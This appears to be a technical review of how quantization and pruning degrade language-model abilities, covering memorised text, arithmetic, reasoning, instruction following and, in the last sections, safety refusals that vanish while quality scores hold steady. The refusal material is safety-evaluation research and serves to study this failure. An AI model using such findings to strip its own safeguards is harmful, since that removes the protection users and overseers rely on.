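Deleting flat directions can remove memorised text, even though earlier research found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, because each example is sharp in a different direction. If each of 1,000 passages depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others, each direction has an average curvature of only 0.1 across all the passages. A direction that helps with grammar in every passage, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average curvature of 1, which is ten times as high.

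The model's activations support this account. At one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the input patterns responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

### What the edited model lost

Merullo and colleagues edited three of the model's 32 layers, chosen because the edit best suppressed memorised text there without much other harm. The edit raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. They then compared the model's scores before and after the edit.

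| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Open-book questions | 93% to 99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

A problem from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, shows how narrow the damage could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both correctly worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and both wrote the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited model answered 220. Other solutions changed more than this one, but the benchmark scores also suggest that the damage was narrow. On MMLU-Pro, the edited model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

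Some tasks lost more than their category averages suggest. The logical reasoning results include BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks on which the model kept 95% of its average score. Its scores on two of those tasks that involve numbers fell much further, from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects.

The apparent gains in logic are less certain. The largest, from 76.4% to 81.2% on 250 true-or-false expressions, is about 1.3 standard errors. Merullo and colleagues also give an example in which the edit corrected the model's answer to "False or not (True) and False". The edited model reached the right answer, "False", only because it made two mistakes that cancelled out: it grouped the terms wrongly and evaluated one of them wrongly.

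Among the closed-book questions, scores fell most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues ordered 26 kinds of fact by how often the two things they link appear together in training text. The ordering is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Scores on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while the score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. The score for multistep arithmetic fell by 60%, so facts as a group didn't clearly outlast arithmetic.

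Merullo and colleagues tested whether the curvature ranking explains these losses by measuring how strongly four tasks activated the flattest half and the most curved tenth of the patterns in the edited layers. Memorised text activated the flat patterns about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book science questions did. Simple sums and closed-book TriviaQA also activated them more strongly than ordinary text did. The tasks that relied more on flat patterns lost more, as the account predicts, though the test covered only four tasks.

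This result could mean that the model memorises its sums, but a precise, general method for addition would also look flat if few of the 20 million tokens needed it. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open.

The order also depends on the edit. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to delete. Balanced Subnet did similar overall damage, with a perplexity of 23.6, but the model kept 98% of its score on closed-book TriviaQA and only 93% on the open-book version, the reverse of the usual order. It also kept 90% of its GSM8K score, compared with 66% after the curvature edit. The test of 26 kinds of fact may contradict this pattern. Its published scores are 74.9 for the original model and 0.268 after Balanced Subnet, which is either a collapse or an error of scale.

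### Reasoning models under rounding and pruning

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, so damaged weights have many chances to introduce an error. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on solutions from its large R1 model. Rounding to 8 bits lowered scores by less than one point on average when they used the best method for each model. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits with AWQ lowered scores by 1.4 points for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, and by 0.8 points for one with 32 billion.

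At 3 bits, scores fell much more on some tests than on others. The table shows scores for two of the Qwen models under AWQ. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 mixes easier and harder competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | 7B: 16 bits → 3 bits | Share kept | 14B: 16 bits → 3 bits | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4% → 89.0% | 97% | 93.9% → 92.6% | 99% |
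| MATH-500 | 94.6% → 89.8% | 95% | 94.6% → 94.0% | 99% |
| AIME, 120 problems | 45.0% → 30.0% | 67% | 55.8% → 47.5% | 85% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.5% → 25.4% | 72% | 51.5% → 44.8% | 87% |
| GPQA-Diamond, above chance | 50.0% → 48.5% | 94% | 63.6% → 54.0% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that quantization does more harm on harder tasks, and the results on the three mathematics tests support this. But difficulty doesn't fully determine which scores fall most. The 7B model lost a third of its AIME score and almost none of its score on GPQA's science questions, while the 14B model lost more on GPQA than on AIME. These larger drops are mostly around two standard errors or less, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

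Some of the smaller differences are even less certain. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of difficulty with the 32B model with 4-bit weights and activations, which lost 4.2 points on AIME, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. The AIME loss is five problems out of 120.

How a model learned to reason may also matter. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for correct answers), lost 15 points on AIME, while the DeepSeek model of the same size lost 10. Only one model was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, so the gap could equally reflect some other difference between the two.

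In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight Llama model with SparseGPT and tested it on facts and reasoning. To test facts, they used MuSiQue, whose questions each combine several facts, and gave the model no supporting passages. The reasoning tests included FOLIO, which covers logical deduction, and Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person with a given timetable was free.

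| Sparsity | MuSiQue, exact answers | MuSiQue, partial credit | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 21.8 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 21.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 13.8 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Zhang and colleagues read this as knowledge failing first, then competition mathematics, then logic. Logic clearly fails last, but the order of the other two depends on how MuSiQue is scored. Suppose a skill counts as broken once it falls below half its original score. Counting only exact answers, MuSiQue breaks at 40% sparsity and AIME at 50%. With partial credit, MuSiQue doesn't break until 60%, after AIME. The samples are also small. MuSiQue's fall from 13 to 6 exact answers in 100 is about 1.7 standard errors,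 AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each row comes from a single run. Results from the 32-billion-weight Qwen model don't help determine the order, because even before pruning it answered only one MuSiQue question in 100 exactly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than quantization does, which is true at 4 bits but not at 3. Averaged over three runs, the same Llama model's partial-credit score on MuSiQue fell from 21.6 to 11.9 with 3-bit GPTQ and to 13.5 with 50% pruning. Its AIME score fell from 65.6% to 46.7% with GPTQ and to 23.3% with pruning. So 3-bit quantization and pruning did about equal harm to factual recall, but pruning did far more harm to competition mathematics.

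Zhang and colleagues also checked whether missing facts explained the low MuSiQue scores of smaller models. When they added ten retrieved passages to each prompt, partial-credit scores for the 7B and 8B models rose from about 4 to about 14, higher than the 32B Qwen model scored without passages. The small models could apparently combine facts better than they could recall them, much as Jin and colleagues found for pruned models.

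### Do errors build up over long solutions?

Accuracy might fall most on hard problems because they need longer solutions, even if no single step is especially fragile. Liu and colleagues speculate that rounding errors accumulate as a solution gets longer. They note that quantized models gained less than the originals when forced to reason for longer.

In the simplest case, damage adds the same risk of a fatal mistake at every token, so the share of correct solutions that stay correct falls exponentially with length. If AIME solutions are k times as long as MATH-500 solutions, the share that stay correct on AIME should equal the MATH-500 share raised to the power k.

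*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores and lengths needed to check this for five reasoning models. The predictions below use the original models' average solution lengths, for which k is between 3.1 and 3.6.

| Model, AWQ at 3 bits | Share of MATH-500 score kept | AIME before | AIME predicted | AIME observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
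| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B | 55% | 24.4% | 3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 98% | 45.6% | 42% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 98% | 57.8% | 54% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 90% | 44.4% | 32% | 12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 99% | 76.7% | 74% | 60.0% |

Four of the five models did worse on AIME than predicted. Each AIME score has a standard error of up to about five points, so the gap for the 14B model could be chance, but length alone does not easily explain the overall pattern. The steps in a hard problem may themselves be more fragile. Alternatively, the original model may have solved many AIME problems on only some attempts, so that a slight loss of skill was enough to make it fail them.

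Comparing long and short solutions can't show whether the risk of error builds up evenly or is concentrated in a few fragile steps, because models write longer solutions to harder problems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the uncompressed R1 model was right in 89% of the shortest 30% of its AIME solutions and 33% of the longest 30%. A better experiment would have the original model write one stretch of each solution and the rounded model write the rest. Stretches of equal length should correct about the same number of answers if risk builds up evenly, but different numbers if a few steps are fragile.

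Lotfi and colleagues found a third way for long solutions to fail, which they call overthinking, where the model reaches the correct answer and then abandons it. They used GPT-5 to help sort the smallest Qwen model's errors on MATH-500, after adjusting GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

| Version | Wrong answers out of 500 | Overthinking errors |
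|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72 | 19 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 142 | 39 |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit weights and activations | 168 | 64 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 265 | 139 |

Overthinking accounts for 62% of the errors AWQ added, but only 29% of those GPTQ added. The calibration data may explain part of the difference, since Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical solutions and AWQ on general text. The count for AWQ may also be too high. The AWQ model's solutions averaged 23,400 tokens, compared with 5,200 before rounding, so it had more chances to reach the right answer without good grounds.

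Lotfi and colleagues gave the original model and the rounded one the same partial solutions and compared their probabilities for the next token. The largest differences came where the original was already unsure what to write next. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" were common at these points, while the probabilities of mathematical symbols changed least. This result could be compatible with the fragile arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues found, because many of the symbols in a solution only repeat earlier ones. An average over all of them could hide a serious loss at the few points where the model has to calculate something new.

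Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the probability of 50 words that express doubt or a change of direction, without changing the weights. With the best setting, the AWQ model's score on MATH-500 rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, while the original model's barely moved, from 85.6% to 85.8%. The AWQ model's overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and its total errors from 265 to 194. Choosing the best setting after seeing the scores probably inflates the gain a little. Even so, the change removed more than a third of the errors that rounding had added, so the rounded model could still solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong.

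## Does instruction following fail before knowledge?

*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that instruction following collapses first, well before knowledge, reasoning or general command of language. The study pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 10% to 70%. Jin and colleagues' tests might have led us to expect instruction following to outlast knowledge, because their pruned models could still use what was in the prompt, as following an instruction requires, after they had begun to lose facts.

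Their main test was IFEval, whose prompts include conditions that a program can check. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives length limits, required keywords and formatting rules as examples. Two of IFEval's four scores count each condition separately, and the other two give credit only if a reply meets every condition in the prompt. Each pair has a strict version and a looser one that allows small slips, such as an extra opening line.

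The 8B model's IFEval score had fallen from 74% to 41% by 30% sparsity. Its score on JSONSchemaBench, which tests whether a model can produce data in a fixed machine-readable structure, had largely collapsed by the same point. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually and was still over half its original level at 50% sparsity. All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the structured-output result, because one misplaced bracket can invalidate a whole reply.

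### Removing whole heads and channels

Salim and colleagues used structured pruning, which removes whole components instead of scattered weights. They removed attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, and channels in the feed-forward layers. They scored each weight w by |g·w|, where g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as w changes. The product estimates how much the error would change if w became zero. They added up the scores in each head or channel and removed the heads and channels with the lowest totals in each layer. This does more damage than SparseGPT or Wanda at the same sparsity, because removing an unimportant head also removes its few useful weights.

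The method computes gradients from calibration data. In their detailed experiments, apparently on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Salim and colleagues used 32 examples from BookCorpus (a collection of books), 32 from GSM8K's training problems, or a mixture. They don't say which text they used for the 8B model. The table gives the 3B results with BookCorpus, and its last two columns show how much of each ability remained. The knowledge score averages MMLU and the two parts of ARC, on which guessing would score about 25%.

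| Sparsity | GSM8K | Knowledge | IFEval | Knowledge kept, above chance | IFEval kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3% | 54.5% | 76.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 18.7% | 50.5% | 70.2% | 86% | 92% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 43.1% | 64.2% | 61% | 84% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 53.2% | 40% | 70% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 32.2% | 40.3% | 24% | 53% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 11% | 37% |

At 50% sparsity, the 3B model also kept just over half its raw knowledge score, but hardly any of that was above chance. Knowledge measured above chance fell faster than instruction following at every level. IFEval has a floor too, since a model can meet some conditions by accident, but the order stays the same even if that floor is as high as 20%. Arithmetic failed first by a wide margin. When a tenth of the components were removed, the model lost three-quarters of its GSM8K score but only 8% of its IFEval score.

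The 8B model lost instruction following faster than knowledge, keeping 55% of its IFEval score at 30% sparsity. But keeping "over half the original accuracy" is weak evidence that its knowledge survived, because a 3B model also kept over half when it was almost guessing.

### Wrong answers and broken replies

Salim and colleagues argue that much of the loss on other tasks is a failure to respond coherently. To test this, they marked a GSM8K reply as degenerate if it compressed to less than 30% of its length or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. The intact model gave degenerate replies 0.3% of the time, compared with an average of 27% across the three kinds of calibration data at 50% sparsity.

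The degenerate replies, 27% of the total, made up 30% of all failures, so about 63% of replies were coherent but wrong. Nor does a degenerate reply show that the model could otherwise have solved the problem. In one example, Quinn is 30, Jane is three years younger than Quinn, and Trent is five years older than Jane. The intact model correctly answered that Trent is 32. The pruned model wrote a long string of added threes and answered 9, but it still correctly put the answer after the marker that GSM8K uses for final answers.

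Repairing the pruned models tests this more directly. Salim and colleagues used distillation, which trains a model to match the token probabilities of a stronger one, here Gemma 3 12B. Training on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the average score over all tasks by only one point, and most of the gain was in instruction following. The best cases were models pruned with GSM8K data. At 40% sparsity, training on Alpaca raised their IFEval score from 37.7% to 47.4%, recovering a quarter of what pruning had removed, but their GSM8K score only rose from 36.9% to 37.0%. At 50%, IFEval rose by nine points and GSM8K fell by two. If the models could still do the arithmetic and were failing only because they followed instructions poorly, GSM8K should have risen as well. After pruning with BookCorpus, the same training didn't improve IFEval at all.

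Other pruned models follow instructions well after distillation. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a pruned and distilled model with three billion weights met 86.7% of IFEval's conditions, compared with 85.0% for an ordinary model of that size and 87.5% for one with nine billion. On GSM8K, the pruned model scored 70.0%, much closer to the smaller ordinary model's 69.3% than to the larger one's 75.4%.

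### Reasoning without stopping

Reasoning models can fail in a related way. They produce a marker to end their working before they give a final answer, and a damaged model that never produces it scores zero even if it has solved the problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found this failure in six pruned models: DeepSeek's Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, its Llama model with 8 billion, and two versions of OpenThinker3.

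The test used problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500 that the intact model had solved, and gave each pruned model 16,384 tokens. As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share that the 7B Qwen model still solved fell from 91.7% to 77.8%. Nearly all the extra failures came from the model running out of tokens before finishing. Unfinished solutions rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong ones rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

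The result was less clear on harder problems. On AIME 2025, unfinished solutions and wrong answers each rose from 18% to 28% over the same range. The model may also be more likely to finish easier problems, so high accuracy among finished solutions doesn't mean it could have solved the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues next checked whether the models just needed more tokens, by letting the unfinished AIME solutions continue to 65,536. At 60% sparsity, only 10 of the 7B model's 68 unfinished solutions ended, and none was correct. At 50%, 36 of 51 ended, but only two were correct.

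On MATH-500, many unfinished solutions contained the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues searched for it after phrases such as "thus" or "we get". This method agreed with a separate language model's judgement on 96% of 250 solutions. At 60% sparsity, they found the right answer in 41% of the 7B model's unfinished solutions and 39% of the 14B model's, typically about 2,000 tokens in. The 14B model's accuracy had fallen from 88.4% to 67.6%, and about 20% of its solutions were unfinished. Counting the unfinished solutions that contained the right answer as correct would restore roughly 8 of the 21 percentage points lost. That estimate may be too high, because a model that keeps switching answers can state the right one without settling on it, as Lotfi and colleagues found with overthinking.

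Nguyen and colleagues fed the intact model's correct solutions to the pruned versions and measured the probability they gave the stop marker where the intact model had stopped. For the 7B model on MATH-500, this probability was 92% at 60% sparsity, so the model could still predict where a solution should end, but it was only 4% at 70% sparsity.

When the 7B model wrote its own solutions, it tended to repeat itself before it had written enough to identify the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had it continue AIME solutions that already contained enough. At 60% sparsity, a paragraph that repeated earlier text was followed by another repeat 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the intact model. New loops began after 6.4% of the paragraphs that added something new, up from 2.6%.

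### How much can better stopping recover?

To get the models to stop, Nguyen and colleagues generated continuations from the same starting text and separated those that finished from those that looped. They averaged the internal activations of each group, took the difference, and added it to one layer's activations at every token. They also tried cutting off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and asking for an answer. The table shows the 14B model's results.

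| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 88.4% | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| 60% sparsity | 67.6% | 26.7% | 37.6% |
| With forced answer | 70.8% | 27.5% | 38.9% |
| With added direction | 72.5% | 25.8% | 42.9% |

Adding the direction recovered about a tenth of the average loss. Some of that gain may not be repair, because steering may also help a model that pruning has barely harmed. OpenThinker3-1.5B averaged 52.0% when intact and 52.4% at 10% sparsity, but 54.9% at that sparsity with the direction added.

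Retraining the surviving weights recovered more, raising the 14B model's LiveCodeBench score to 51.8%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that heavy pruning destroys some ability as well as preventing models from stopping. The comparison is harder to interpret for smaller models because the training solutions came from the intact 14B model, which could have taught them new skills. At 70% sparsity, the 14B model finished none of the LiveCodeBench problems it had solved before pruning.

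### The same model under rounding

Kurt tested rounding on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Salim and colleagues' main result. Its IFEval score was 78.9% at 16 bits and 79.1% with the 4-bit Q4_K_M format. Instruction following also held up under 4-bit rounding in Qwen3-4B.

Under the harshest 3-bit format, Q3_K_S, the model kept 94% of its IFEval score, 89% of its MMLU score above chance and 88% of its GSM8K score. After 10% pruning with BookCorpus, the 3B model kept similar shares of its IFEval score and its MMLU score above chance, but only 26% of its GSM8K score. The IFEval drop under Q3_K_S is about two standard errors, so its true size is uncertain, but there is no sign here that instruction following fails first.

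Kurt's results also show how easily a formatting error can be mistaken for missing knowledge. He scored the same GSM8K replies twice. The lenient score accepts the correct final number anywhere in the reply, while the strict score also requires the expected answer format.

| Format | GSM8K, lenient | GSM8K, strict | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 77.6% | 24.6% | 78.9% |
| Q5_0 | 79.1% | 37.7% | 80.1% |
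| Q4_K_M | 77.4% | 14.5% | 79.1% |
| Q3_K_M | 73.2% | 9.9% | 77.2% |
| Q3_K_S | 68.3% | 22.1% | 73.9% |

The model's strict arithmetic score fell by 41% with Q4_K_M, while its lenient score barely fell. The strict score was also higher for Q3_K_S than for Q3_K_M, although the model solved fewer problems with Q3_K_S. The strict score mostly reflects how the model habitually presents its answers, and rounding can shift that habit in either direction. IFEval doesn't capture this habit, since the IFEval score barely changed between 16 bits and Q4_K_M.

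A fairer test would mark content and form separately on the same reply. If a prompt asks for the capital of Mongolia in lower case, "Ulaanbaatar" is the right city but wrongly capitalised, while "paris" is in lower case but is the wrong city. A single pass-or-fail mark would count both as the same failure. Standard knowledge tests usually avoid this problem by having the model rank fixed options, but that makes them hard to compare fairly with a test of written replies such as IFEval.

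### Is the calibration text to blame?

*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) describes C4 web pages as the default calibration text for pruning. These pages rarely show an assistant answering a request, so instruction following might look fragile only because the calibration text has few examples of it.

The 3B model gives some evidence against this objection. At 10% sparsity, switching the calibration data from books to mathematics problems raised its GSM8K score from 18.7% to 70.8%, but its IFEval score only from 70.2% to 70.9%. At 50% sparsity, IFEval was 28.1% with books and 30.9% with mathematics. The GSM8K examples are at least questions with answers, but they contain few instructions about form. Salim and colleagues used Alpaca only to repair models, not to choose what to prune, so they didn't test the objection directly. The result of such a test is hard to predict, since *Is C4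 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that calibrating on a task's own data doesn't necessarily help with that task.

Unsuitable calibration text can't fully explain why models fail to stop. In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues calibrated the pruning on reasoning the models had written themselves, and the pruned models still looped.

Pruning without calibration text is another way to test the objection. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, scored each feed-forward channel by the range of its incoming weights and removed those with the narrowest range. After 10% pruning, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 56.1% to 43.3% on MMLU and from 26.8% to 14.2% on GSM8K, but its IFEval score rose from 9.4% to 13.1%. This is weak support for Martra's conclusion that instruction following is the sturdier ability, because a base model has had no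 instruction tuning and so had little of that ability to lose. Its IFEval score peaked at 16.5% after 40% pruning, when its MMLU score was near chance and its perplexity had risen from 9.3 to 42.2, so it probably met the additional IFEval conditions by accident.

The instruction-tuned 1B model started with a higher IFEval score than the base model, but 40% pruning reduced that score from 36.4% to 14.6%, about the same as the base model's after equal pruning. Martra suggests that the changes from instruction tuning are stored in the channels that this method removes first. Instruction following can therefore collapse even when pruning uses no calibration text that might underrepresent it. However, knowledge and arithmetic collapsed too, with MMLU falling from 45.6% to 26.1% and GSM8K from 33.9% to 1.7%.

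## Do refusals fail before task skill when a model is compressed?

Refusals can fail while a compressed model's ordinary answers still look good, but whether they do depends heavily on the compression format and on how researchers count refusals. The strongest evidence that refusals fail first comes from Kadadekar, who tested six small models: Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and Mistral-7B.

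The study covers 51 model-format pairs. Six are baselines, with the four smaller models at 16 bits and the two larger ones in the 8-bit Q8_0 format. The other 45 are 34 GGUF copies (going down to the 2-bit Q2_K format), five 4-bit AWQ copies and six 4-bit GPTQ copies. Each copy answered 735 quality prompts, such as requests for summaries and short programs, and 468 safety prompts.

Two of the three quality scores measure how closely a reply resembles a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and BERTScore compares their meaning using another language model. The third score measures coherence. Kadadekar calls a copy a *hidden danger* if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10, a combination that someone who checked only quality would approve.

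Nine copies met this definition. The table shows how many percentage points each one moved from its baseline. The last column comes from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a project report on the same 51 pairs.

| Model and format | BERTScore | Refusals, by keyword | Refusals, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
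| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not given |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

The refusal percentages are consistent with 220 prompts per copy, so the smallest drop measured by keyword matching is at least 2.5 standard errors. Seven of the nine hidden dangers are AWQ or GPTQ copies. In the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal rates fell by 25 and 48 points, but BERTScores also fell by about 13 points, so a quality check would have caught both copies.

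### Lost refusals or reworded ones?

Kadadekar's reported losses match the keyword scores, which count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase. The judged scores come from Gemma 3 12B, a language model that scores the whole reply. The two scores can differ widely. Mistral-7B's baseline refused 24% of harmful requests by keyword and 91% according to the judge, because it tends to refuse in words that aren't on the keyword list.

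Compression can also change how a model words its refusals. In Kadadekar's data, the copies that lost the most refusals also wrote longer remaining refusals, with more varied openings. A keyword count may score some of these reworded refusals as compliance. In the 2-bit Q2_K format, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 57 points by keyword count but only two points according to the judge.

Both GGUF copies in the table lost only 3.6 points when judged, far short of the 10 the definition requires. Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the classifications, which is hard to reconcile with such small drops. The evidence for the AWQ and GPTQ losses is much stronger. Banterhearts reports that they average 34.5 points with Gemma as the judge and 34.4 with Claude.

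### Why did quality rise?

GPTQ, which rounds a model's weights, raised Llama-3.2-1B's ROUGE-L score by 27 points and its coherence score by 18, and also raised its BERTScore. Rounding should not make a model much better. Banterhearts suggests that the rounded model wrote longer, more structured replies that happened to resemble the reference answers. If so, the higher scores reflect a change of style more than a gain in skill.

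The software may also have contributed. The baselines and other GGUF copies ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Hugging Face Transformers, so a GPTQ copy differs from its baseline in both weights and software. A difference in how the two programs present a prompt or end a reply could both raise the quality scores and lower the refusal rate. For the Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which stayed in Ollama, BERTScore rose only 1.9 points and the judged refusal rate fell only half a point.

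Testing the unrounded models in the Transformers library would distinguish between the two explanations. Kadadekar loaded 16-bit copies from Hugging Face to examine their internals, but took the refusal baselines from Ollama.

Even without this problem, similarity to a reference answer is a poor measure of task skill. Kadadekar used MMLU and ARC to check capability but left them out of the definition of hidden danger, so the study doesn't directly compare refusal with knowledge or arithmetic. Banterhearts reports that refusal changed by more points than BERTScore in 37 of the 45 compressed copies, but the two scales aren't comparable.

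Kadadekar also examined whether quality and safety rise and fall together within each model. All 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. Noise could easily produce this pattern, because each correlation is calculated from only a handful of copies of a model. If the sign for each of the six models were decided by a coin toss, a pairing would show both signs 97% of the time. The result supports Kadadekar's practical conclusion that developers can't use quality scores in place of a safety test, but it doesn't show that refusal is the more fragile behaviour.

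### Did anything inside the models predict the failures?

Kadadekar examined the internal activity of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies and six unrounded models. One test compared the *refusal direction*, a pattern of activations associated with refusing harmful requests, in each rounded copy and its original. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and close to 0 if they were unrelated, stayed above 0.97 in every copy. Rounding therefore turned the direction by less than about 14 degrees.

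The direction was therefore still present in models that had stopped refusing many requests. But cosine similarity doesn't measure how strongly a prompt activates the direction or whether later layers still respond to it, and either could have changed while the angle stayed nearly the same.

In another test, Kadadekar looked for neurons associated with safety by selecting, in each layer examined, the 5% whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. On average, these neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too large to be chance. Rounding may especially damage safety, or neurons with strong responses may tend to have larger weights, which can have larger rounding errors whatever the neurons do.

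Neither measure distinguished the hidden dangers from the other copies, nor did changes in the model's confidence or in its uncertainty about its first token. But the comparison was weak, because a measure that tracked refusal perfectly could still have failed to separate the two groups. Seven of the 11 rounded copies were hidden dangers. At least two of the other four, the Qwen2.5-1.5B copies, had also lost many refusals and were in the other group only because their quality had fallen too.

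### Four bits without a loss of refusals

The GGUF results from the same study are strong evidence against a general rule that refusals fail first. Across all six models, the 4-bit Q4_K_M format changed judged refusal by at most 2.7 points, while AWQ changed it by up to 56.8 and GPTQ by up to 51.4. The last two maxima are larger than any judged loss in the table above, so they may come from Mistral-7B, whose judged losses Banterhearts doesn't list.

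Q4_K_M is slightly more precise, at about 4.85 bits per weight compared with about 4.0 for AWQ and GPTQ, but that can't explain the whole gap. Q3_K_S uses only about 3.4 bits per weight, and its largest change in judged refusal was an 8.2-point increase, in Phi-2.

AWQ and GPTQ may have done more harm because, according to Banterhearts, their calibration data contained no safety prompts. The difference in software could explain the results equally well.

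AWQ did much less harm in a larger set of tests. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. They ran each version at six sampling temperatures and collected about 322,000 responses, roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature. Six language models judged whether the responses complied with harmful requests.

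With 4-bit AWQ, compliance stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safeguards. Its compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit rounding can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

A high refusal rate before compression doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive it. Banterhearts' figures imply that both Llama-3.2 models began with judged refusal rates of about 100%, yet the AWQ copies' rates were 37 and 23 points lower. A model that refuses every test prompt may do so by a wide or a narrow margin, and the refusal rate doesn't measure that margin. Kadadekar's AWQ results also came from different software, which could account for the disagreement too.

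Earlier studies had mixed results. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Kadadekar cites the same work, along with Kharinaev and colleagues' 2025 comparison of quantization methods, as evidence that compression can damage trustworthy behaviour while the model stays generally useful. More recent studies also report selective losses. Agnihotri and colleagues describe instruction following, refusal and compliance with deceptive requests as degrading independently. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with little change in perplexity when they rounded its attention memory instead of its weights.

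### Is sampling a larger risk than rounding?

Prasad and Pal identify temperature as the larger risk. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If the model gives token i a score z_i, that token's probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(z_i/T). As T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, while at T = 1 it samples from its ordinary probabilities.

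Higher temperatures made refusals much less consistent in vulnerable models. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1, even where the average compliance rate changed only modestly. The combined effect of rounding and high temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

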